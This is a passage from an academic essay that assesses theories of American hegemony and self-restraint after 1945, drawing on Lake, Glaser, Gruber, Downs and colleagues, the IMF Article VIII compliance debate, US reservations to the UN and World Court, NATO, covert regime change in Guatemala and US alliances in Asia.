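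These results show a weakness in the measures. Canada trades heavily with the United States partly because the two share a long border. When a government goes many years without diversifying its trade, Lake reads this as tacit acceptance of American influence, but it may only show that the alternatives are far away. The alliance measure understates American authority in some cases. Saudi Arabia and Israel score zero on it because they have no formal treaty, as Lake acknowledges. All four indicators record dependence, and Lake has to infer legitimacy from its persistence.

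### What subordinate states do

Lake's main result is that states under American hierarchy spend a significantly smaller share of their economic output on defence than states outside it, which he takes as a sign that they give up some sovereignty in return for protection. He also reports that they are more open to trade, especially with other countries under the same dominant state. The United States is more likely to help them in a crisis, and they are more likely to join its wars, though often with few troops or none. Lake argues that even a symbolic declaration of war involves some sacrifice and shows respect for the dominant state's authority.

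*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online teaching notes, reran the defence analysis on Lake's data with a statistical model better suited to skewed spending figures. Security hierarchy was again associated with lower spending. The estimate implies that a one-point rise on the security index, roughly the gap between no hierarchy and Panama's 1995 score, is associated with a fall of about 77 per cent in defence spending relative to the economy. Economic hierarchy had no significant effect. The chapter also found that countries high on the security index were less likely to start militarised disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year fell from as much as 8 per cent at the bottom of the scale to under 1 per cent at the top.

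Lake reports in a footnote that the effects of hierarchy typically become statistically insignificant when he adds controls for region. He attributes this to the way hierarchy clusters by region, which makes the two influences hard to separate. He may be right, but Western Europe differs from South Asia in wealth, history and neighbours as well as in its ties to Washington, and the data are not enough to establish which difference matters.

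Lake also compares regions and finds that those with more American hierarchy tend to be more peaceful. His main exception is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which developed into a security organisation only after the United States had left Vietnam. Western Europe also fits his argument poorly, because by his own measures American economic hierarchy there had vanished by the early 1970s, yet the region stayed peaceful and kept trading. Security hierarchy lasted longer, so NATO may explain the peace, but economic hierarchy seems to have been unnecessary.

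The finding on defence spending does not support Lake's theory over its rivals either. Kindleberger's theory also implies that small countries will spend little when a large one protects them. So does Glaser's, because a government that trusts its protector needs fewer weapons of its own.

### Why authority limits the ruler

In Lake's account, weaker states constrain the dominant state because they confer its authority and can withdraw it, so no institution has to bind it beforehand. If it stops protecting them, or gives orders on matters they never handed over, they no longer have a duty to comply. It must then use threats or payments to get each thing it wants, which takes more resources than relying on authority. Countries that have let foreign troops in are more vulnerable, because the forces that protect them could also be used to coerce them. Lake therefore thinks the dominant state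 has to show in advance that it will stay within the agreed limits.

Lake (2001), in *Beyond Anarchy*, takes his example from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Gulf states let Washington direct their foreign policies during the crisis. He writes that the United States also formed a multilateral coalition "to bind its own hands". This brings him close to Ikenberry, though the coalition was temporary and the United States led it. Lake also argues that voluntary institutions among fully sovereign states constrain their members much less than hierarchical ones do. Defenders of the self-binding claim would therefore have to say which kind of institution NATO was. Lake would expect an alliance of sovereign equals to constrain Washington only loosely, while in a hierarchy most of the constraint would have fallen on the allies.

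The limits Lake describes on a leading state's authority protect weaker states as a group better than they protect any one of them. He argues that authority comes from subordinate states collectively, never from a single one. As long as enough states in a region accept the leader's role, it can punish one that does not, and the others will regard the punishment as legitimate. An ally with an unusual grievance may therefore have little protection.

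### Bargaining without duty

Glaser doubts that the allies felt any duty. A dominant state can get very favourable terms without threatening force, because it can decline to sign. A country that needs protection will accept a lopsided deal if the alternative is no deal, and will keep to it for fear of losing its benefits. It will behave the same way whether it thinks the terms are legitimate or just the best available.

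Glaser sees disobedience in NATO allies' low military spending. Washington has complained for decades that they break their spending commitments, which is odd behaviour for states with a duty to comply. Lake treats the same low spending as a benefit the allies received in return for obeying. Both descriptions can be partly true, since an ally may follow Washington on nuclear strategy and ignore it on budgets. But if so, the authority was much narrower than Lake's language of rulers and commands suggests.

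Lake's own history contains a good deal of bargaining. A 1949 American law required countries that took military aid to give the United States facilities and operating rights on their territory. Washington also tied the number of troops it would keep in Europe to German rearmament, and it implied to the other Europeans that it might rearm Germany without them. Lake says Washington used this threat effectively to extend its authority over them.

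The best-documented case of pressure concerns West Germany and nuclear weapons. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make them on its own territory. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that German leaders repeatedly doubted the American nuclear guarantee and tried to obtain an independent deterrent, but gave up because the United States threatened to abandon them militarily if they continued. The usual explanation is that West Germany trusted the guarantee and so didn't need its own deterrent. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

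If Gerzhoy is right, West Germany's nuclear restraint was hardly willing compliance with American authority. But he also argues that threats of abandonment work only when the ally depends on its protector and believes the protector will stay if it complies. An ally that expects to be abandoned anyway has good reason to build the bomb. To coerce West Germany, the United States therefore had to make a credible promise to stay, and institutions such as NATO's joint command may have helped make that promise credible.

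Glaser discusses both threats and confidence but does not connect them. In the main text he cites Gerzhoy's study as evidence of threats, while in an earlier footnote he says that confidence in the stronger ally explains much of why Germany and Japan went without nuclear weapons. Weaker allies probably both trusted the stronger one enough to think compliance worthwhile and feared the consequences of defying it.

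### When the preferred option disappears

In Glaser's account, a weaker state accepts a poor deal because it needs something from the leader. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber describes a different situation, in which the leader changes what happens to a state that refuses. He argues that states may voluntarily join an institution and end up worse off than before it existed. They join because the states that benefit would go ahead without them, and being left outside would be even worse. Gruber calls the ability to go ahead without them "go-it-alone power".

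A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Leader | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 5 | 5 |
| Both join | 8 | 3 |
| Leader goes ahead without the weaker state | 7 | 1 |

As long as the institution needs both signatures, the weaker state will refuse, because it prefers 5 to 3. But if the leader can go ahead with other partners, it gains by doing so, getting 7 instead of 5, and trade and investment move towards the new group. The weaker state can then no longer keep its 5. It gets 3 if it joins and 1 if it stays out, so it joins. Nobody has threatened it, and its parliament may ratify the treaty by a large majority, but it is 2 worse off than when it started.

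The leader's threat to go ahead alone has to be credible. If doing so gave the leader a payoff of only 4, it would prefer to keep the old arrangement, and the weaker state could safely refuse.

Ikenberry would count joining at 3 as a gain, because his weaker states compare membership with life beside an unrestrained hegemon, which is the 1 in the bottom row. Gruber compares membership with the 5 they had before. The two can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about consent. The example fits the rest of Ikenberry's theory less well. The weaker state already prefers 3 to 1, so a leader with go-it-alone power does not need to offer restraint to get it to sign.

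Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, he returns to the European case and argues that its architects could remove the status quo from others' options. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but rejects his explanation of why institutions have multiplied and balancing has declined.

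The argument fits 1945 less well than the 1990s. Few Western European governments wanted to keep the status quo, and several pressed Washington for money and a military commitment. The historian Geir Lundestad called this an "empire by invitation". Trade comes closer to Gruber's pattern, since Britain would have liked to keep lower tariffs within its empire and the United States wanted to end them. But Britain made concessions largely because it needed an American loan, which is the kind of bargaining Glaser describes.

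### Whose consent

Lake has since revised his theory, conceding something to these critics. *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020) argues that the United States ruled indirectly, through groups in other countries whose wishes were close to its own. Lake pairs Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, with Adolfo Díaz, a president of Nicaragua whom Washington supported before the war. A small friendly group can govern only by autocratic means, but when the group is large, indirect rule is compatible with democracy and "appears" voluntary.

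In the model in Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024), policy lies on a line from 0, which the opposition wants, to 1, which Washington wants. Without American support, the friendly group moves policy to a point equal to its leader's competence multiplied by its political effort. With competence of 0.8 and effort of 0.5, policy settles at 0.4. American support worth 0.25 raises the effort to 0.75 and moves policy to 0.6. The United States thus provides 0.25 in support for a shift of 0.2, which is worthwhile only if it values what is at stake highly enough. Lake therefore expects indirect rule where the assets at risk are large and governing takes few resources.

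The opposition is worse off in this model, a point that the earlier model of order exchanged for compliance tended to obscure. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that, for this reason, such interference is likely to produce hostility towards the dominant state. Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, thinks Lake has shown convincingly that the institutions founded after 1945 were not a contract among equals, but objects that Lake takes each group's preferences as given and says too little about where they came from.

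In the revised theory, American leadership lasts only while American and allied interests align. Lake (2018), in *International Legitimacy Lost?*, argued that these interests had been drifting apart for decades, and that Trump was a product of the order's troubles rather than their cause. Ikenberry's theory implies that institutions should have slowed this drift or softened its effects.

West Germany shows how hard it is to judge consent even in a democracy. Adenauer repeatedly won elections on a policy of alliance with the West, so the policy clearly had many supporters. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had resisted rearmament within the Western bloc because they feared it would make the division of Germany permanent, but they accepted NATO membership in 1960. By then, the reunited Germany outside both blocs that they preferred was no longer an option, partly because of Adenauer's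 alliance with Washington.

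## The case that leading states accept only limits they can afford

The West German case concerns how freely a weaker state consented. The self-binding account also requires the stronger state to have given something up, and many critics doubt that the United States gave up much. They suspect that it accepted limits because keeping them required little change from what it would have done anyway. Like Mearsheimer's view of institutions, this would make American compliance poor evidence of restraint.

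### An orchestra that plays easy music

In the early 1990s several lawyers and political scientists reported that governments kept most of their treaty promises, although they rarely faced punishment for breaking them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, blamed breaches on vague wording, weak administration and unexpected change, and recommended advice and technical help over sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of these findings but rejected the conclusion drawn from them.

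They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose the commitments they make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

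This is a selection problem, because governments' expectations about compliance helped to decide which treaties they signed, so the treaties available for study are not a fair sample of possible treaties. To correct for it, a researcher needs some measure of how difficult each treaty is. Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that lowers tariffs to 20 per cent is deep if they would otherwise have stood at 60, and has no depth if they would have fallen to 20 anyway. Researchers cannot observe the tariff that would have existed without the treaty, so they have to estimate it from the level at signing or from the earlier trend. Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude.

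Suppose there are ten possible rules. Obeying the first would require a hegemon to give up 1 unit of benefit a year, the second 2 units, and so on up to 10. The hegemon signs only the first three and always obeys them, so observers record perfect compliance. Yet it gives up only 6 units a year, when obeying all ten rules would have required 55. Careful drafting can make the record look better still. If an escape clause reduces the sacrifice required by the eighth rule from 8 units to 2, the hegemon will sign that one too. It can then point to a commitment on a serious subject while giving up a total of only 8 units a year.

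Any sensible state limits how much it will give up. In Ikenberry's theory, too, the leading state accepts restraint only because it values its allies' cooperation more than the freedom it gives up. Besides showing that Washington accepted only limits it could tolerate, the critics therefore need to show that it would give up very little, or that it stopped obeying a rule when the rule became burdensome.

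Downs and colleagues give a reason to expect the first. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of punishment for cheating are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. This is the promise-keeping condition from the realist case, applied to which promises states make in the first place. The model concerns states in general, but the implication is worst for a state that nobody can easily punish, since it can credibly make only shallow commitments.

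Their examples from arms control fit this well. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The treaties from the end of the Cold War made real cuts, including 40 per cent of the warheads covered by the START agreement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call these cuts deep, because the Soviet system that would have gone on building weapons had disappeared. The point is reasonable, but it also shows a weakness in the method, because a critic who can choose the comparison after the event can make almost any treaty look shallow.

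In trade, they found that demanding rules and stronger enforcement were adopted together. The WTO's founding agreements removed many trade barriers and stopped a losing government from blocking a ruling or the retaliation that might follow. The United States accepted that procedure, and some of the rulings later became burdensome for it. A state that wanted only limits it could easily meet had little reason to make them easier to enforce, unless it expected to win most of the cases.

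### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The clearest attempt to separate selection from constraint concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on loans. New members can delay accepting indefinitely. Once they accept, they cannot formally withdraw, and the IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach. Researchers can therefore compare countries that have made the promise with those that have not.

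Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared countries that had promised not to restrict payments with countries that had not, using data on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Her statistical model accounted for economic growth, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, and how long a country had gone without restrictions. A typical country that had not made the promise had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments in a given year, against 69 per cent for a country in the same circumstances that had made it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and vanished by the sixth year. Simmons thought that governments kept the promise mainly to protect their reputation with investors and traders, who could take their business elsewhere.

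One objection is that governments signed when they were ready to comply. Von Stein (2005) used the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug.

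Some reasons for signing, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict together, so that unmeasured causes could affect both. Her estimate of the treaty's own effect fell to 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted restrictions, and to almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII serves mostly to screen governments. The effort needed to qualify keeps out those that would not comply, so investors can infer from a signature which kind of government they are dealing with.

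Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may bring its policy into line before signing because it is about to be bound. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable. They showed that much of the gap between her result and the original one came from a different way of handling time and had little to do with selection.

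They then paired between 42 and 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had looked nearly identical over the previous four years. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. However, the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points, and the pairing doesn't account for differences between countries that researchers cannot measure.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the same dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes fewer assumptions about their distribution. They concluded that both sides had been partly right. Article VIII made signatories about 6 points less likely to restrict payments, a smaller effect than Simmons had found, but one that lasted about ten years. They estimate that signing would have had a larger effect on non-signatories,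 of more than 10 points.

The United States is one of 38 members that Simmons lists as never having broken the rule in Article VIII. Compliance was easy for Washington because other members were short of dollars, so it had little need to ration foreign exchange. The IMF rule that did become burdensome for it concerned the dollar's fixed value, and it broke that rule in 1971. A modest effect on ordinary members also does not carry over easily to the leading state. If investors enforce the promise by taking their money elsewhere, they have less influence over the country that issues the world's main reserve currency.

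### What Washington gave up and kept in the 1940s

The drafting of the larger American commitments gives some idea of the burdens American officials and senators feared, though statistics cannot measure the burdens those commitments would have imposed.

Under the United Nations Charter, the United States promised not to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and to carry out the Council's decisions. It kept a veto over amendments to the Charter and over every substantive Council decision, including any directed against it. The one notable exception is that it must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, though it can still veto sanctions or force in that dispute.

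The great powers took some care over how they presented the new voting rules. U.S. Department of State minutes from 1945 show the American delegation reviewing a joint statement on the rules. One paragraph described the League of Nations system, in which any council member could usually block a decision. The next noted, at China's request, that non-permanent members would individually have no "veto" under the new system. New Zealand's government later said that it had accepted the Charter under pressure.

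*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) quotes the judge Richard Goldstone, who sees "no question" that the United States and other great powers would have stayed out without the veto. The article treats this as a common assumption and, as its title suggests, regards the vetoes as avoidable. Either view gives little support to Ikenberry's claim that the United States bound itself. If Goldstone is right, Washington would not have accepted a Charter that could be enforced against the United States, and if he is wrong, it obtained an exemption that it did not need in order to join.

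The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, but a state may consent in advance to whole classes of cases. In July 1946 John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, urged the Senate to give this advance consent. He argued that it would mean a great deal for a country able to impose its will widely to submit to impartial judgement instead, which is close to the self-binding argument in its purest form. Wilcox records in *The United States Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction* that the Senate agreed with only two votes against. But its resolution excluded matters essentially within American domestic jurisdiction, and LeGro describes how an amendment by Senator Tom Connally added the words "as determined by the United States of America" to that exclusion.

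The United States had agreed to be sued over international law but reserved the right to decide which cases this covered. Switzerland faced this reservation when it sued over shares in an American company that Washington had seized during the war as enemy property, but the Court dismissed the case on other grounds. In his *Interhandel* dissent, Lauterpacht (1959), the British judge on the Court, argued that a state which reserves the right to decide whether it is bound has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction at all. Others read the reservation more narrowly. *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* rejects the suggestion that Washington could use it to keep disputes over the use of irritant and plant-killing chemicals in war out of court.

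Other states could use the eight-word American reservation against the United States, because a state that is sued can rely on its opponent's reservations. When the United States sued Bulgaria over an airliner shot down in 1955, Bulgaria invoked the American reservation, and the United States dropped the case.

Article 5 of the NATO treaty leaves similar discretion. If one member is attacked, each of the others must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". In the Brussels Treaty, signed a year earlier, Britain, France and the Low Countries had promised to give any member attacked all the military and other aid in their power. American senators would not accept anything so automatic, because they wanted Congress to keep its power to decide on war. So the United States gave up the option of ignoring an attack on Western Europe but kept its choice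 of response.

Even so, Article 5 looks deep by the measure Downs and colleagues recommend. The United States had gone almost 150 years without a peacetime alliance with a European power. Both the status quo and the earlier trend pointed to no commitment, so even a weak promise was a large departure.

The United States helped write the charter of the International Trade Organization but never ratified it. More than fifty governments signed the charter in Havana in 1948. It covered employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements as well as tariffs. President Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, but the Senate never voted on it, and his administration stopped seeking approval at the end of 1950. The GATT, which the United States had joined by executive agreement, survived. Under it, the United States could no longer freely raise the tariffs it had agreed to limit. But it kept existing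 laws that conflicted with many of the other rules, and in 1955 the other members gave it a waiver for its restrictions on farm imports.

Protectionists opposed the charter because it would have placed burdensome limits on the United States, which fits the argument that a hegemon refuses such limits. But several business groups complained that it contained too many exceptions for other countries. A state may also reject a rule because it would restrain its partners too little, and the charter's failure in Congress does not show which reason mattered more.

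### Limits that became expensive

In all four cases, the exemptions covered the areas where a rule might have hurt the United States most. The usual reply is that governments cannot foresee how burdensome a rule will become. Suppose a rule is a small burden at signing but a much larger one twenty years later. A state that would accept only small burdens will then break the rule or leave the agreement. If it still obeys, something other than the original bargain must explain why.

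The World Court provides one such test. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. Expecting the case, Washington had announced three days earlier that it was excluding Central American disputes from the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. But in its 1946 declaration accepting that jurisdiction, it had promised six months' notice, and the Court held it to that promise. Once the notice clause had proved to be a real limit, the United States withdrew from the case and then ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. After the Court ruled against it in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

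NATO is much harder for the critics to explain, because the United States stayed in the alliance after the danger had grown beyond anything the senators of 1949 had debated. When the Senate approved the treaty in July 1949, the Soviet Union had not yet tested an atomic bomb. By the 1960s, a war over West Berlin could have destroyed New York. From 1969 any member could leave on a year's notice, but the United States stayed and kept promising to defend its allies. The evidence is still incomplete, since no Soviet attack ever came and the United States never had to show that it would keep that promise.

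### What a cheap promise is worth to a weak state

Another reply is that weaker states can gain from a promise even if the leader gives up nothing by making it. Suppose that a small country could build an export industry for 100. The industry would earn 120 if the American tariff stayed low and nothing if it rose. The government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the tariff will stay low, so it expects to earn 96 and does not build. Washington does not actually intend to raise the tariff. If a treaty makes this clear and lifts the government's estimate to 95 per cent, the expected return is 114 and the investment makes sense. The treaty has no depth, since American conduct is the same with or without it, but the small country is better off.

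This is von Stein's screening effect from the weaker states' point of view. It works only if a government that planned to cheat would have found the treaty harder to join, and treaties are hard for the United States to join because two-thirds of the Senate has to agree. But other states learn mainly about the government in office at the time. The Western Europeans in Ikenberry's account also worried about the next president, and screening does little to ease that fear.

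### Troops in Europe

Stationing troops in Europe is the best example of a commitment that was expensive from the beginning. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the NATO treaty would mean keeping large numbers of American troops there more or less permanently, and Acheson said it would not. Less than two years later Truman decided to send four more divisions. After a long argument the Senate supported him, though it wanted a say over any further ones. For much of the Cold War the United States kept roughly 300,000 troops in Europe. They cost a great deal of money, and many of them would have died in the first days of a Soviet attack, which would have made it difficult for any president to stay out of the war.

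Anyone who judged the American commitment by the text of Article 5 would therefore have badly underestimated it. The deployment also went against the trend of bringing American forces home after 1945. But no clause of the treaty required it, and a president could reverse it, as Washington sometimes reminded its allies. Truman sent the divisions after North Korea had invaded the South, when many in Washington feared that Western Europe might be next. The depth of this commitment depends on how many troops the United States would have sent to hold off the Soviet Union without the treaty.

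## The case that the order was a Western club

The United States stationed those troops in Western Europe, where it also made its firmest promises. NATO's twelve founding members, not counting their colonies, had about a seventh of the world's people. Several critics argue that the United States restrained itself toward this minority and a few other rich countries, but not toward the rest of the world.

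### International and bounded orders

In *Bound to Fail*, Mearsheimer distinguishes an international order, which includes all the great powers, from a bounded order, which leaves out at least one. The leading state in a bounded order usually uses it to compete with a rival outside. He thinks the Cold War had both kinds. The international order was thin, consisting mainly of the United Nations and a few arms control treaties through which Washington and Moscow dealt with common dangers. Each superpower also ran a much thicker bounded order, and the American one included NATO, the IMF and the GATT.

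He concludes that the American-led order of the Cold War was neither liberal nor international. Its members traded fairly freely and many were democracies, but he argues that Washington encouraged trade mainly because richer allies would be stronger against the Soviet Union. The United States tried to build an order that was both liberal and international only after the Cold War, when it had no rival to balance, and he regards that attempt as a failure.

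The order's membership was not strictly Western. Ten of the GATT's 23 founding members were in Asia or Latin America, including India and Brazil, and communist Yugoslavia belonged to the IMF from the start. Even if the order was a Western club used against a rival, the United States could still have accepted limits on how it treated the other members.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations at American University in Washington, similarly points out in *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the Soviet bloc, China, India and much of the developing world were largely outside the order for most of its history. He argues that the order's admirers have mistaken the West's experience for the world's.

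The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2018), in *The Myth of the Liberal Order*, disputes the motive for the order as well as its reach. He argues that the long peace among the great powers came from a dangerous balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and then from a short period of American dominance. In his account, Washington engaged with the world to protect democracy at home, and the institutions were largely a by-product of containing Moscow. If so, the United States restrained itself only toward countries whose help it needed for containment. Michael Mazarr (2018), in *The Real History of the Liberal Order*, replied that the order was neither a myth nor an accident. Allison's argument fits NATO better than the Bretton Woods institutions, which governments designed while Moscow was still an ally.

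### Coercion and bargains with dictators

Patrick Porter, a professor of international security at the University of Birmingham, made the broadest case against the order in a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and then in *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020). He accepts that the postwar world was richer and less violent than before, but argues that admirers leave out how the United States kept order, often by breaking the rules it recommended to others.

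Some of his evidence comes from inside the core. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, and Greece stayed in the alliance under military rule. During the Suez crisis, the American Sixth Fleet followed British ships in the Mediterranean, interfering with their radar and shining lights on them at night. The United States promoted free trade but subsidised its farmers and restricted imports when that suited it. Under Ronald Reagan, the share of imports subject to restrictions doubled.

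Porter describes the order outside its core as a system of clients. The United States supported Suharto in Indonesia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and the Saudi monarchy, and it overthrew governments or tried to, in twelve countries by Porter's count. The most systematic study of the subject does not list four of them (Ghana, Greece, El Salvador and Argentina). Its author examined the Greek coup of 1967 and the Argentine coup of 1976 and concluded that Washington had taken no active part in either. Porter's general point holds, but his list of countries needs more careful checking.

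### Counting American attempts at regime change

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke found 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989.

O'Rourke's definition covers operations meant to replace a country's effective leadership by significantly altering its ruling elite, administration or institutions. An operation is covert if the intervening state does not publicly acknowledge its role. She counts campaigns against a country, so several plots in quick succession make one case. She requires at least three primary documents for each case. She leaves out secret aid that kept friendly rulers in power, but includes five cases in which Washington helped a governing party win elections.

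American-backed forces took power in 25 of the covert cases, or 39 per cent, and in 4 of the 6 overt ones. Support for armed dissidents succeeded in only 4 of 35 attempts, while military coups succeeded in 9 of 13. Washington's preferred party won in three-quarters of the 16 cases involving elections, though many of those parties were already ahead in the polls.

The total of 64 somewhat overstates the damage to the self-binding account. More than a third of the covert campaigns were against the Soviet Union and its allies, and nobody claims the United States had bound itself in its dealings with them. The more relevant cases are the eighteen covert and three overt campaigns that O'Rourke calls hegemonic, meaning they aimed to keep a country politically subordinate. All were in Latin America or the Caribbean. Across the whole list, at least six covert operations tried to replace a liberal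 democracy with an authoritarian government.

The list also includes France, Italy and Japan, so membership of the core did not prevent interference. But in those countries the United States secretly helped political parties win elections, while elsewhere it often armed rebels or encouraged officers to seize power. French voters had good reason to resent this interference, but Guatemalans faced much greater danger from it.

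According to O'Rourke, international norms did not stop these operations but gave Washington a reason to hide its part in them. Secrecy reduced the expected damage from breaking the rules, though in more than 70 per cent of the Cold War cases someone publicly accused the United States at the time. In a set of reviews of her book in *H-Diplo*, an online forum on diplomatic history, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) praised the evidence but questioned her claim that American leaders had weighed risks and benefits rationally. Grauer pointed out that the first eighteen covert attempts against communist governments all failed. One explanation he considers is that the United States was too strong to care much about failing. If that is right, it also had little to fear from breaking its promises to weak countries.

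### Guatemala, 1952–1954

In 1950 Guatemalans elected Jacobo Árbenz, an army colonel, as president. His land reform of 1952 took uncultivated land from large estates and paid the owners in bonds, at the value they had declared for tax. The biggest loser was the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower that had declared very low values. For the first large tract, Guatemala offered about $3 an acre, and the State Department later demanded about $75 on the company's behalf. Árbenz also relied on advisers from Guatemala's small communist party, though American officials disagreed about how close his government was to Moscow.

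President Truman approved a plot with Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, in 1952, but called it off when word got out. Eisenhower approved a new one the next year. The CIA chose an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, trained a few hundred men in neighbouring countries, and set up a radio station that pretended to broadcast from inside Guatemala. Castillo Armas crossed the border in June 1954 with fewer than 500 men and won very little ground. But CIA aircraft bombed the capital, and Guatemala's officers refused to fight because they feared that the United States would invade if they defeated him. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. The United States then forced out the officers who had replaced him until Castillo Armas was in charge.

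The United States had promised not to do this. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States, to which both countries belonged, denied any state the right to intervene in another's affairs "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever". Guatemala also appealed to the Security Council, which on 20 June called for an end to any action likely to cause bloodshed. Five days later, when Guatemala asked for a further hearing, the Council voted five to four to keep the matter off its agenda. Britain and France had been inclined to let Guatemala speak, but abstained after the Eisenhower administration warned that it might otherwise oppose them over Egypt and North Africa.

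Guatemala had a treaty, a seat in two international organisations and an elected government, and none of them protected it. The charter's wording was much stricter than the NATO treaty's. But the United States lost little by breaking the charter, because it could get a friendly government in Guatemala without Guatemala's consent, and its major allies were unwilling to quarrel with it over Guatemala. Castillo Armas reversed the land reform. A civil war began in 1960, lasted 36 years and killed around 200,000 people.

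### One alliance in Europe, several in Asia

Guatemala was a small country in a region that Washington had long regarded as its own. Asia offers a fairer comparison with Europe, because the United States wanted allies against communism in both places. It signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines, and a three-way pact with Australia and New Zealand. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), founded in 1954, had eight members but, unlike NATO, no joint command.

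Ikenberry attributes the difference to how little Washington wanted from Asia. Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Powerplay* (2009) that the United States wanted control over its Asian allies. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, hoped to unify his country by force, and in June 1953 he released about 25,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the armistice talks. On Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek hoped to reconquer mainland China. Either could have dragged the United States into a much larger war. Cha argues that a strong state has more control over a weak ally in a one-on-one alliance than in a council, where the weaker members can combine.

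The agreements that accompanied the treaties support Cha's argument. South Korea left its army under the American-led United Nations Command. Taiwan accepted that it would not use force without American agreement, except in emergency self-defence. In both cases the institution mainly restrained the ally, and the United States promised protection partly to get the ally to accept that restraint.

Control cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also wanted to control a risky ally in Europe and did so through NATO. West Germany put its new forces under the alliance's command in 1955. One difference is that West Germany's neighbours were willing to help, while Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines had recently fought Japan and did not want to join an alliance with it. A Pacific version of NATO would therefore have been difficult even if Washington had wanted one.

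Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein put more weight on identity in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002). They accept that power and threats mattered, but argue that these do not explain why SEATO was so much weaker than NATO. American officials saw Western Europeans as relatively equal members of their own community, with a shared religion, civilisation and political tradition, and saw Asians as part of an alien and in some respects inferior community. These perceptions were partly about race. On this account, officials gave a say in allied decisions to the governments they considered fit to have it.

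Prejudice probably made Washington quicker to dismiss a multilateral alliance in Asia, but strategic need could outweigh it, and shared identity did not by itself earn an ally better terms. Australia and New Zealand were mostly white, English-speaking democracies, yet their 1951 pact with the United States had no joint command. It committed each party only to act against a common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes", the same formula as in the Philippine treaty. Turkey was largely Muslim, and officials had to stretch the idea of a North Atlantic community a long way to include it. But it had a large army and a border with the Soviet Union, and it joined NATO in 1952.

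### What defenders of the order concede

Ikenberry could accept all of this, because he never claimed that the bargain reached much beyond the industrial democracies. He holds that it was real among those countries and that others could join it after 1991.

William Wohlforth, himself a realist, defended this kind of scholarship in an *H-Diplo* debate on Porter's book (Craig, Drieschova and colleagues 2022). He wrote that scholars such as Ikenberry knew the United States bullied allies and supported dictators. They took this for granted and asked whether the order also contained forms of cooperation that realism could not explain. Porter had shown the order's costs, Wohlforth argued, but "you cannot do a net assessment by only looking at costs". He also complained that the book did not compare the American order with any other. Porter agreed that more comparison was needed, and he had already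 granted that the American order was more liberal than its predecessors.

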